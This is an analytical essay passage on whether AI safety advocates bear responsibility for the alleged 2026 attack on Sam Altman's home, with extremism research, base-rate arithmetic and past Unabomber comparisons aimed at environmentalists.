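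These comparisons show that sincere belief in a great evil is a very poor predictor of violence, so an observer can infer almost nothing about sincerity from the absence of violence. They don't show that the argument is invalid, since everyone in them might be failing to live up to their beliefs. But a critic who applies the argument only to AI safety advocates needs to explain what makes them different. The obvious answer is that extinction is worse than anything else on the list. That strengthens the second premise but not the third, since someone who rejects murder whatever the stakes will still reject it when the stakes are higher.

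The Dossier's other question was when, after enough failures, lawful campaigning becomes a dereliction of duty. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered the equivalent question about dictatorship. Politicians censor opponents, prosecute rivals and ignore the legislature, and no single step feels like the one that makes assassination or armed revolt acceptable. Would-be dictators take advantage of this by moving gradually. The same could be true of AI, where each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last. An advocate who intended to turn violent at the decisive moment would struggle to recognize it, and would be constantly tempted to decide that it had come.

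## The warning that a believer would attack, and the attacks of 2026

An AI safety advocate can reject the consistency argument and still have a follower who acts on it. Critics warned about such a follower three years before the attack on Sam Altman's home.

### Warnings before the attack

In April 2023, a few weeks after the *Time* article, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter, warning him that readers might become violent and accusing him of scaring teenagers. One reader of *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, Zvi Mowshowitz's record of the argument, took the remark about teenagers as a sign that LeCun wasn't trying very hard. Others said Facebook's recommendation software had done plenty of harm of its own, though that has no bearing on whether a frightened reader might hurt somebody.

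LeCun's other complaints were less specific. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about what she calls AI panic, quoted him in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* as calling the doomers' rhetoric "dangerous and unethical" and almost indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion. The harm he described in The Decoder was mostly despair, though he also mentioned anger. Weiss-Blatt accused Yudkowsky of "explicitly advocating violent solutions to AI", but that is different from predicting that someone would attack. Émile Torres came closer to a prediction later that year by arguing that talk of violence was becoming normal among people in AI safety.

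None of these critics predicted who would attack, whom they would target, or when. LeCun's prediction was modest because one violent reader would be enough to make it true.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate. Prosecutors say it was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, who worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. They allege that less than an hour later he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, with a chair. According to the criminal complaint, he told security guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). Nobody was hurt in either incident.

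Police arrested him there and found a document that he had apparently written. Local News Matters reported that its title was "Your Last Warning". Federal authorities say that in it he argued against AI, called for killing and other crimes against the chief executives and investors of AI companies, and listed names and supposed addresses. He also wrote of "our impending extinction". If he was going to urge others to kill, he allegedly added, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". He seems to have wanted to live up to his own call for murder, rather than to prove that he believed in extinction, so his reasoning is similar to the consistency argument but slightly different.

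A few months earlier, Moreno-Gama had apparently thought differently. According to Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), relaying reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, he told the producers of a podcast that he had considered "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. The headline uses the word "urged", but the report describes him only as having considered such attacks. In a recorded interview, however, he said of this kind of violence that "it's not practical. It's not worth it."

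That is roughly Yudkowsky's argument against terrorism. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama had repeated it in his own words and attacked anyway. Nobody outside the case knows what changed. But this is some evidence that telling people violence won't work is not enough to restrain everyone, especially since, in the words quoted, he objected only that killing executives was impractical.

His known connection with organized advocates was slight. PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack. He posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". This account comes from PauseAI, which had an interest in playing down the connection. But 34 messages in two years is few for a forum where active users may post that many in a day.

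Diamond Ward, the suspect's public defender, described him as a kind, hard-working person who had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). If she is right, he was an AI safety advocate in the ordinary sense before the attack, so advocates can't simply say that he was never one of them.

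San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house, and with attempted arson and other crimes. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* gives the possible sentence as 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors separately charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. They allege that he traveled from Texas to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026). Ward called the case "a property crime, at best" and said her client had been in a mental health crisis. Officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

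Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, and the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. In June, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were trying to identify a young woman who had called Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him, though the call alone is weak evidence of that. The allegations were still untested on July 8, when a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

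### Other incidents

Two days after the fire, somebody fired a gun near Altman's property, and police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. The Dossier counted this as a second attempt on the same target and presented both incidents as the work of the doomers' followers. But Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, wrote that it remained unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman. Without a known motive, the shooting can't support any theory about what AI safety advocates cause.

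The motive in Indianapolis is clearer, but it is a different one. On April 6, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilor who had supported a data center project in his district. The attackers left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to *‘Existential risk’: AI Panic Getting Out of Hand*. Residents had already been protesting the project's effects on the environment and the neighborhood. A person can hate a nearby data center for its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence, and the note doesn't mention extinction. The shooting belongs in a history of violence over AI, but critics would need more evidence to blame it on people who warn about human extinction.

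The Zizians are a harder case. They were a small group around Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to work on AI safety and then fell out with Yudkowsky's institute and the community around it. Reporters have linked the group to the deaths of six people between 2022 and January 2025: two of its own associates, a landlord in California, another associate's parents in Pennsylvania, and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont.

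None of these people worked on AI, and the landlord had been in a dispute with the group over rent. Some observers trace the violence to ideas that LaSota developed from discussions in AI safety circles, such as the theory that a rational person should never give in to a threat. Others describe the group as more like a cult, with extreme views about animal rights, a series of personal quarrels, and AI mostly in the background. The case raises fair questions about the social world in which AI safety grew up, but it is a poor example of somebody killing to stop AI.

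Of the 2026 suspects, the clearest follower of Kaczynski is the Italian influencer whom police arrested in Rome. Moreno-Gama is known to have invoked Mangione. Mangione links him indirectly to Kaczynski, having posted a partly admiring review of Kaczynski's manifesto, but a young man who talks about "Luigi-ing" someone may not know about that review. A critic who calls Moreno-Gama a new Unabomber is comparing his alleged actions with Kaczynski's rather than claiming that he admired Kaczynski.

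### Competing explanations

Weiss-Blatt told *Fortune* that groups like PauseAI and the protest group Stop AI can lead to radicalization. RealClearMarkets quotes her as saying, "The warning signs were there all along." She cited a lockdown at OpenAI's offices in November 2025, which followed an alleged threat from a man who had been involved with Stop AI. Some evidence in Moreno-Gama's case supports her. He allegedly wrote about extinction, spent time on a forum devoted to preventing it, and went to the home of Altman, the best-known person building the technology. He would be unlikely to have chosen Altman if he had never heard that AI might kill everyone.

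He drew on warnings from the AI industry as well as from campaigners. According to RealClearMarkets, his manifesto cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had predicted that extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026. It also cites Amodei's statement at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". This complicates the argument that doomers are to blame, because Amodei's company builds some of the most powerful AI in the world.

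Altman had issued such warnings too. Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article in Techdirt put him first among the people she blamed for spreading doomsday scenarios, ahead of Yudkowsky. She quoted his description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and argued that OpenAI used fear as marketing. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* adds that he signed a letter about the risk of extinction and wrote that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". An executive's warning that AI could kill people may be more provocative than a campaigner's, because the executive is asking them to accept the risk while he continues his work, rather than trying to stop it.

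Economic grievance is a more plausible explanation of hostility to AI in general than of this attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that most Americans are pessimistic about AI, generally because of its effects on jobs and human relationships. Anger at companies can also make violence seem acceptable without any influence from science fiction. In an Emerson College poll taken about a week after Thompson's killing, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing completely or somewhat acceptable. Moreno-Gama's remark about Mangione suggests that he was aware of this sentiment, and his alleged list included investors. Still, the passages that the authorities have quoted are about the end of humanity rather than wages.

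His lawyer and his parents attribute the attack to his state of mind. His parents said he had never hurt anyone and had recently developed mental health problems, for which they had been trying to get him effective treatment. An FBI official said the attack was planned and "not spontaneous". Both accounts could be accurate, since people in a mental health crisis can make plans. Ward also told the court that he is autistic. That may affect how the court treats him, but it doesn't explain the attack, because almost no autistic people firebomb houses.

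Moreno-Gama's lawyer has put her client's mental health at the center of the case, a kind of defense that Kaczynski rejected. Prosecutors have emphasized Moreno-Gama's writings. Each side has reasons to prefer its version, so neither the charges nor the defense statement is a neutral account of his motives.

Several of these explanations may be partly right. Fear of extinction could explain why he chose Altman, and a personal crisis could explain why he allegedly attacked when nearly everyone else with the same fear did not.

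### What researchers on extremism say

The best-known academic work on the subject is *Stop the Machines*, a book by Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence. The book covers insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who all share Kaczynski's view of technology as a single "mega-machine" that people must dismantle completely. Lubrano distinguishes material grievances, such as lost jobs, from grievances about lost meaning and identity, and from the belief that technology threatens humanity or nature itself.

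Fear of extinction by AI belongs in the last of these categories, but Moreno-Gama doesn't fit neatly into any of Lubrano's three movements. Some terrorism researchers therefore expect violence over AI to come increasingly from people outside any established movement.

They also treat extinction as an unusual grievance because the harm hasn't happened yet. A weaver who smashed a loom had already lost income, but a person who fears superintelligence is reacting to a prediction. On their account, such a person becomes dangerous only if he finds the prediction credible and believes that no lawful way to prevent extinction remains. An advocate who tells followers that politics is hopeless may therefore be increasing the danger, but so may a critic who wants to treat peaceful campaigners as extremists, because that would confirm to the campaigners that nobody in power will listen. The researchers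 make the second point themselves, and they state that skepticism about AI is not a sign of extremism.

Jordyn Abrams makes a similar distinction in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written for GNET, an international network that studies extremists' use of technology. She calls Kaczynski the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism but describes many grievances about technology as legitimate. She separates people whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or one type of it such as AI, from extremists who have another goal and use hostility to technology to attract recruits. Her scale runs from anarchists who want to bring down the entire industrial system to people who cite concerns about AI to justify a targeted attack. Kaczynski and Moreno-Gama, if he is guilty, would therefore both count as anti-tech extremists, but at nearly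 opposite ends of the scale.

Abrams also cites research that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is the most direct evidence for the forecast claim, and critics could use it more than they do. But an association doesn't show that fear of technology leads to support for violence, since people who distrust every institution may be more likely both to fear technology and to approve of violence. Technological fear also covers much more than fear of extinction by AI, and approving of violence in a survey is very different from committing it.

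Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study terrorism, have long distinguished the radicalization of opinion from the radicalization of action, because most people with radical opinions never act on them and some people who commit political violence had no strong opinions beforehand. If they are right, reducing the number of people who believe in AI doom might not reduce the number of attackers by much.

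In her earlier article for Tech Policy Press, Abrams compared apocalyptic talk about AI to the propaganda of the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to create urgency and justify its brutality. She argued that ordinary ethical rules no longer seem to apply when people think they are living in the last days. She also mentioned neo-Nazis who attack power stations and other infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society. Both groups wanted the end to come, or at least welcomed it. AI safety advocates are trying to prevent the catastrophe they fear, and ordinary rules will still apply if they succeed. Her comparison works better as a warning about how an individual listener may act on a sense of urgency than as a description of the movement.

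### What one attacker can show

Nearly everyone who attacks an AI executive for fear of extinction will believe that AI may cause extinction. Critics who want to call the belief dangerous need to know how many believers attack, which can't be inferred from the attackers' beliefs.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that 100,000 Americans worry about extinction enough to join a group or sign an appeal, and that one of them carries out an attack within three years. Suppose also that in the population as a whole, one person in two million carries out an ideological attack over the same period. Then

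rate among believers = 1 ÷ 100,000 = 10 per million

rate in the population = 1 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5 per million

Believers look 20 times as dangerous as other people, but a police force that treated all 100,000 of them as suspects would be wrong about the 99,999 who attacked nobody.

The factor of 20 isn't reliable either, because it depends on a single case. When something happens once, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number of events runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. Among 100,000 people, that is a rate of 0.25 to 56 per million, so believers could be anywhere from half as dangerous as everyone else to more than a hundred times as dangerous.

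The rate also depends on who counts as a believer. If ten million Americans think AI could well cause extinction, the same attack gives a rate of 0.1 per million, a fifth of the ordinary rate. A critic who counts only members of campaign groups and an advocate who counts everyone who tells a pollster they are worried can draw opposite conclusions from the same attack.

The arithmetic also shows how safe LeCun's prediction was. If each of the 100,000 believers independently had a one in 100,000 chance of attacking, the probability of at least one attack would be

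1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63 percent

A conviction would establish that at least one person who feared extinction attacked someone over AI, so advocates could no longer say that this never happens. It would not show that other believers are likely to attack, because almost any cause with enough followers will eventually attract someone violent, including causes that nobody thinks of as dangerous.

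### Influence, encouragement and blame

Critics who say the doomers caused the attack may mean that their ideas influenced the attacker, that they encouraged him, or that they are to blame for what he did.

If the authorities have quoted the document accurately, the ideas almost certainly had some influence. He wrote about extinction in the terms that advocates use, and he allegedly attacked the people who, according to those ideas, are responsible. It is much harder to show that he would have stayed peaceful without them. He might have recovered from his crisis and gone back to college, or he might have come to hate some other chief executive. The forecast claim depends on this question, and the published evidence doesn't settle it.

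A person can influence an attacker without encouraging violence. The American constitution protects even speech in favor of violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, a test the Supreme Court set in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. Most people judge more strictly than the law and would condemn someone who hinted at violence or praised past killings. But prosecutors haven't accused any advocate of saying such things to Moreno-Gama, and he is the only person they describe as calling for murder.

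In his debate with Shapira, John Alioto in effect treated the airstrike passage as indirect encouragement, because talk of force by governments makes force in general seem normal. That is possible, but showing it would require a link between the passage and the attack, and the sources that RealClearMarkets names from the manifesto are two statements by Amodei.

Speakers can be to blame for violence they didn't encourage, if they were careless and the harm was foreseeable. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chemical company is poisoning a town's water, and a reader shoots the company's director. Most people will blame only the gunman if the report is accurate, but will also hold the reporter partly responsible if she made it up. In 2020 people set fire to telephone masts because of false stories that 5G networks were spreading Covid, and few would excuse those who invented the stories just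 because they hadn't told anyone to burn a mast.

So how much someone blames AI safety advocates depends on whether they think the warnings are reasonable. Weiss-Blatt, who considers the scenarios made up, can consistently hold the advocates partly responsible, and someone who thinks the danger is real can consistently refuse to. But neither can use the attack to settle the argument about AI, because their judgment about blame already assumes an answer to it.

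Even an accurate warning can be carelessly worded. According to a commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, when a podcast host asked Yudkowsky what advice he would give to high school students, he said they should not expect to live long. He may have believed it, but it gave a frightened 17-year-old nothing to do. If the terrorism researchers are right that despair about lawful remedies makes violence more likely, this kind of remark is riskier than the airstrike passage, which at least describes a law that a reader could campaign for. After LeCun's warning in 2023, Yudkowsky could hardly say that the possibility of an attack by a believer had never occurred to him. He and other advocates had a duty to reject private violence clearly, and he had already published such a rejection when LeCun wrote to him.

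If alarming statements make a speaker partly responsible for the attack, that standard applies to the companies too. Amodei would be at least as responsible as Yudkowsky, since the suspect reportedly cited him. Within hours of the fire, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everyone to de-escalate their rhetoric and tactics. He also posted a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker.

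## How the comparison persuades, from environmentalists to AI safety

People who hear an AI safety advocate compared to the Unabomber may think less of the advocate without ever deciding what the critic meant or whether it was true. Critics of environmentalists were already using Kaczynski's name this way in the 1990s. Their experience shows how the comparison affects an audience and how it can harm the people who make it.

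### When an association is evidence

Guilt by association means judging a person or view by a resemblance or link to someone discredited. Logic textbooks usually treat it as a kind of *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the speaker instead of what the speaker has argued. The philosopher Douglas Walton broke it into two steps. The critic first concludes that a person is bad because they are linked to a group that deserves condemnation, and then that nobody should accept the person's argument because the person is bad.

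Either step can fail. According to *An Introduction to the Study of Fallaciousness*, anyone who argues this way must give the audience reasons to believe that the association exists and that the guilt should carry over. Its example is an attack on Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish critic of environmentalists, in which a writer lumped his work with two works that readers had already dismissed and gave neither kind of reason.

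In an account of one of Walton's later books, Scientific American reported his view that personal attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when someone's character bears on the issue. Suppose a former employee of an AI company says she has seen alarming test results that she can't publish. People have only her word for it, so it matters if she has lied before or belongs to a group that approves of bombings. If she could publish the results, other people could check them, and her associations would hardly matter. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock goes further than Walton and denies that personal attacks are a distinct fallacy, in the sense of a common and deceptive mistake in reasoning.

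On either view, an association with Kaczynski could be good evidence about some questions and worthless for others. If an AI safety group gave money to a convicted bomber, that would say a lot about whether the group tolerates violence. It would say nothing about whether engineers can control a superintelligence. Most advocates have no link to Kaczynski of any kind, only some opinions in common with him. (The leaked workshop minutes that suggested "be Ted Kaczynski" are the nearest thing to an exception, and they are relevant to conduct rather than to the danger of AI.)

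### "Al Gore or the Unabomber?"

In June 1997, Reason's *Sources* (1997) advertised an online quiz that asked people to tell the writing of Al Gore, then vice president, from the Unabomber's. *Sources* printed two samples about fulfillment, one from the Unabomber's manifesto and one from Gore's book *Earth in the Balance*. Gore wrote that industrial civilization's "great engines of distraction" seduce people with a false promise of fulfillment.

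The quiz is funny and quite hard, but it moves attention from whether a claim is true to who else has made it. Someone who guesses wrong learns that Gore and Kaczynski wrote similar sentences, but not whether consumer goods make people happy or whether Gore's policies were any good. Gore wanted governments to protect the environment through treaties, taxes and better technology, all of which Kaczynski thought useless.

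The sample from the manifesto was also misleading. *Reason* printed a sentence saying that technology doesn't bring satisfactory fulfillment, with "technology" in square brackets. Kaczynski was writing about "surrogate activities", his term for the artificial goals that people pursue when they have no serious ones. The edit made him sound more like Gore than his original wording did.

Honest quotations would probably have worked nearly as well. The manifesto has 35,000 words, or roughly 1,700 sentences. A quiz-maker comparing it with a book of 5,000 sentences has 8.5 million pairs to choose from, and a dozen of those are bound to sound alike. Kaczynski attacked leftists at length, so someone could make an equally good quiz from the manifesto and a conservative newspaper column.

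A discredited name can also change what people think a sentence means. In the 1940s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked American students about the statement that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". Those who thought Thomas Jefferson had written it, as he had, took it to mean modest political agitation, while those who thought Lenin had written it took it to mean revolution. Asch concluded that the students had understood different statements, rather than formed different opinions of the same one. Something similar may happen when a critic mentions Kaczynski just before quoting an advocate who wants to "shut down" AI.

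### Ron Arnold and "ecoterror"

Ron Arnold, a leader of the "wise use" movement against environmental restrictions on land use, was a friend of Gilbert Murray, the timber lobbyist whom Kaczynski killed in 1995. In 1997 Arnold published *EcoTerror: The Violent Agenda to Save Nature: The World of the Unabomber*. *Conservative Spotlight*, a profile of Arnold from that year, says the book describes more than a thousand crimes by radical environmentalists since 1970. It adds that Kaczynski took biocentrism, the belief that nonhuman life has value of its own, "to its logical extreme". Critics now use a similar consistency argument against people who fear AI.

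Arnold had better grounds for the association than the quiz-makers did. Kaczynski made wild nature his positive ideal, and he justified killing Thomas Mosser partly by claiming that Mosser's firm had helped Exxon repair its image after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Scholars still disagree about how sincere his environmentalism was. In *20 Years Later*, Barnett (2015) reads the manifesto as radical environmentalist rhetoric, while others think Kaczynski borrowed the language because it was useful to him.

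But Arnold's title links a thousand crimes to the Unabomber, who committed very few of them. Arnold himself told his interviewer that planting pipe bombs where there were people was "entirely different" from "monkeywrenching", the sabotage of machinery such as logging equipment.

Bron Taylor (1998), in *Religion, violence and radical environmentalism*, pointed out that people had accused radical environmentalists of terrorism long before Kaczynski expressed any sympathy for them, so he gave an existing accusation a famous example. Taylor also described how Arnold used Martha Lee's research on the radical group Earth First!. Lee had concluded that it was "possible, if not highly probable" that more radical movements would emerge, and that those expecting an apocalypse would be the most threatening. Arnold used her analysis to support a claim that widespread ecoterror was already emerging.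 In *Ecologist to Unabomber?* (Los Angeles Times, 1996), a researcher with five years' experience of these groups had argued instead that the terrorist label was inaccurate, because most radical environmentalists regard all life as sacred and this restrains them.

An essay from the Foundation for Economic Education applied the comparison more broadly, saying that views comparable to the Unabomber's had been in print for more than two decades. It claimed to find such statements on every page of *Ecotactics*, a 1970 handbook with an introduction by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. One passage it cited complained that an aggressive technology was destroying other forms of life. The essay included this example while acknowledging that the passage's writer had decried violence.

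Arguments like these slide from a weak claim to a strong one. Applied to AI, the slide goes roughly like this:

1. Kaczynski feared what AI would do to people.
2. AI safety advocates fear what AI will do to people.
3. So they think like Kaczynski.
4. Kaczynski's thinking led him to murder.
5. So the advocates are dangerous.

The first two statements are true. The third is true if "think like Kaczynski" means sharing that one fear, but the fifth follows only if the phrase means sharing the beliefs that made him a killer. Few listeners will notice the change of meaning. A critic challenged on the fifth statement can also retreat to the first, which nobody can deny, and return to the fifth once the challenger has gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this maneuver "motte and bailey", after a kind of medieval castle whose defenders lived in a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, and withdrew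 to a fortified mound, the motte, when anyone attacked.

Readers can reverse the claim even if the writer doesn't intend it. The title of the Pessimists Archive essay says that the Unabomber was an AI doomer. A month later, a reader may well remember it as saying that AI doomers are Unabombers, which doesn't follow.

### The Heartland billboard

On May 3, 2012, a digital billboard beside the Eisenhower Expressway outside Chicago began showing Kaczynski's mugshot with the words "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, had paid for it to promote its climate conference later that month. The next day, after an outcry, the institute's president, Joseph Bast, promised to switch it off within the hour. *Plug pulled on controversial global warming billboard* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported that the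 outcry came from both allies and opponents.

Heartland also planned to feature Fidel Castro and the murderer Charles Manson in the series, and possibly Osama bin Laden later, according to its press release, which the National Wildlife Federation's *Heartland suggests and quickly retracts that believing in climate change* (2012) reproduced from *The Guardian*. To explain the series, Heartland said on its website that the most prominent believers in global warming were not scientists but "murderers, tyrants, and madmen" (quoted in Nonprofit Quarterly, 2012). Legal Planet's *Murderers, tyrants, global warming, and the Heartland Institute* (2012) preserved another passage, in which Heartland argued that believing in global warming was "more than a little nutty" and that some really crazy people used it to justify frightening behavior.

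These are very different claims. The one about crazy people is true of almost any widely held belief. The one about prominent believers was absurd in 2012, when the belief's best-known supporters included Gore and most of the world's scientific academies. Bast later retreated from both. Scholars and Rogues' *Bast responds to Laden et al's criticism of the Heartland Institute* (2013), a hostile blog post, quotes him denying that the billboard had equated people who accept climate science with serial killers. He could deny this because the billboard only implied it, by showing a face next to a sentence.

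The campaign cost Heartland a lot of money. State Farm and the military insurer USAA withdrew their support within a week, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012). Scholars and Rogues put the total loss at $1.315 million in corporate donations. That figure comes from an opponent, and some of the loss may have had other causes. Earlier in 2012, the climate scientist Peter Gleick had obtained internal Heartland documents by deception, which exposed its donors to pressure from campaigners, and the General Motors Foundation had stopped giving before the billboard went up.

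Heartland lost allies as well. The writer Donna Laframboise, a critic of the UN's climate panel, pulled out of the conference, and a Republican congressman threatened to. Most of Heartland's Washington staff, who worked on insurance, left and founded a separate think tank, the R Street Institute. Heartland called the ad an experiment and said, in a statement copied by thinc.blog (2012), "We do not apologize for running the ad".

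Critics who compare AI safety advocates to the Unabomber may not lose sponsors as Heartland did. Heartland depended on insurance companies with millions of customers, many of whom believed in global warming, while a newsletter writer or an anonymous account has no such sponsors. Nobody seems to have measured how the billboard affected the opinions of the people who drove past it. The sponsors' reaction shows that it embarrassed them, but it could still have made some drivers a little more suspicious of environmentalists.

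### Answering without repeating the name

The billboard ended with a question, and every obvious answer was bad for the person giving it. Someone who says "Yes, but I'm not a murderer" concedes that murder is a natural thing to discuss. An AI safety advocate is in the same position when an interviewer asks her about the Unabomber. If she explains how she differs from Kaczynski, the audience hears their names together again, and her denial may become the headline.

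The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested something like this in 1981, in experiments with newspaper headlines about political candidates. Asking in a headline whether a candidate had links to the Mafia damaged his reputation nearly as much as asserting that he did. Even a denial left readers with a somewhat worse impression of him than a neutral headline did.

Denials can still help. Corrections usually reduce belief in a myth, and although psychologists once worried that repeating a myth to correct it might make people believe it more, later studies have mostly failed to find this. The candidate in Wegner's experiments was better off with the denial than with the accusation alone, but it was still unfair to him, because he would have been better off still if nobody had brought up the Mafia.

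Jamie Henn of the climate group 350.org answered Heartland without defending himself. "We're the mainstream," he told Mongabay (*Heartland Institute losing major corporate sponsors*, 2012), and he said the radical fringe was the people who put mass murderers on billboards. He could answer this way because most Americans who saw the billboard already knew somebody who believed in global warming. A group the audience had never heard of would find this much harder, since the comparison might be the first thing people learned about it.

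### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used Kaczynski's name very differently in April 2000. His *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", quoted the manifesto's scenarios about intelligent machines at length. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil names Kaczynski as the writer only on the next page, so the argument troubled Joy before he knew whose it was.

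One of Kaczynski's 1993 bombs had maimed Joy's friend David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, and Joy thought he could easily have been next. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. But he wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not dismiss his argument, and that he saw some merit in the reasoning of that one passage.

Joy then made his own case, mostly from other sources. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and spread out of control. He suggested giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and he wanted scientists and governments to agree on this openly, with verification, as they had tried to do with biological weapons.

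Both the Gore quiz and Kurzweil's book withhold the author's name and then reveal it. In the quiz, the reveal is meant only to make the reader think worse of Gore. When Joy learned who had written the passage in Kurzweil's book, he took it as a reason to examine the argument harder. He also agreed with part of the forecast while rejecting the remedy and condemning the crimes, whereas the comparison usually doesn't separate the three.

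Even so, Joy's own argument would have been just as strong without the Kaczynski passage, and quoting it gave opponents an easy way to describe him. His candor was admirable, but an advocate who wants people to talk about machines has little to gain from imitating it.

### What people call terrorism

No published experiment seems to have tested how the Kaczynski comparison affects people's opinions of AI safety advocates. Some experiments on related questions help, starting with those on how people decide what to call terrorism.

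Huff and Kertzer (2018), in *How the Public Defines Terrorism*, showed 1,400 American adults short descriptions of violent incidents and asked whether each was terrorism. The descriptions randomly varied the tactic, casualties, target, place, attacker and motive, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. Respondents were more likely to see terrorism in a bombing that hurt nobody than in a shooting that killed two people. Whether the target was civilian or military made little difference, though legal definitions rely heavily on that distinction. Motive had a large effect, with respondents most likely to see terrorism when the attacker wanted to change policy or overthrow a government, and least likely when he had a personal dispute.

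Huff and Kertzer then used their results to predict how Americans would classify an incident like the 2017 Las Vegas mass shooting, depending on how someone described it.

| Description of the attacker | Predicted chance that a person calls it terrorism |
|---|---|
| History of mental illness | 35% |
| No clear motive | 48% |
| Wanted to change policy | 66% |
| Wanted to change policy, and Muslim | 73% |

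The killing is the same in every row of the table, but the figures for a killer with a history of mental illness and one who wanted to change policy differ by 31 percentage points. The lawyers in the case of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home are arguing over much the same details. The figures are a model's predictions about a shooting, so the difference for a firebomb would not be the same. But a commentator who calls a suspect "the new Unabomber" attributes a political motive before any court has established one.

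The study provides less evidence about peaceful advocates, because its respondents classified acts of violence and nearly all AI safety advocates have committed none. It can't show whether hearing Kaczynski's name makes people see a treaty proposal as violent.

### Radicals, moderates and who ties them together

If the public saw some advocates as extremists, the others might suffer by association or look sensible by contrast. When a movement's extreme members change support for its moderates, researchers call it the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

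The first experiment had 1,116 participants and concerned animal rights. Everyone read about two groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, doused meat trucks in blood and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's aim was moderate or radical. The second group was moderate, and its description never changed. The other experiment, with 1,656 participants, did the same for climate groups, and the radical tactics were damaging property and throwing stones and bottles at the cars of oil company employees.

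Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. Both increases are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical tactics reduced support for the group using them by much more, nearly a full point on the seven-point scale. Participants seem to have thought the moderates less extreme by comparison, and so identified with them more. Party affiliation made no difference.

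A radical aim by itself had no reliable effect on support for the moderates, even when the radical group demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year. For AI, this suggests that Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide ban may do little to help or hurt researchers who only want safety testing, and that an attack in the movement's name would affect them more.

Simpson and colleagues warned that their design probably favored the contrast, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. They also thought the effect might shrink or even reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the radicals and moderates were really one group. Critics who compare AI safety advocates to Kaczynski are trying to do this, even though he never belonged to the movement and his violence predates it. Advocates have an incentive to show that the groups are separate, and Duffy reported in *The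 attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that the mainstream groups quickly distanced themselves after the attack.

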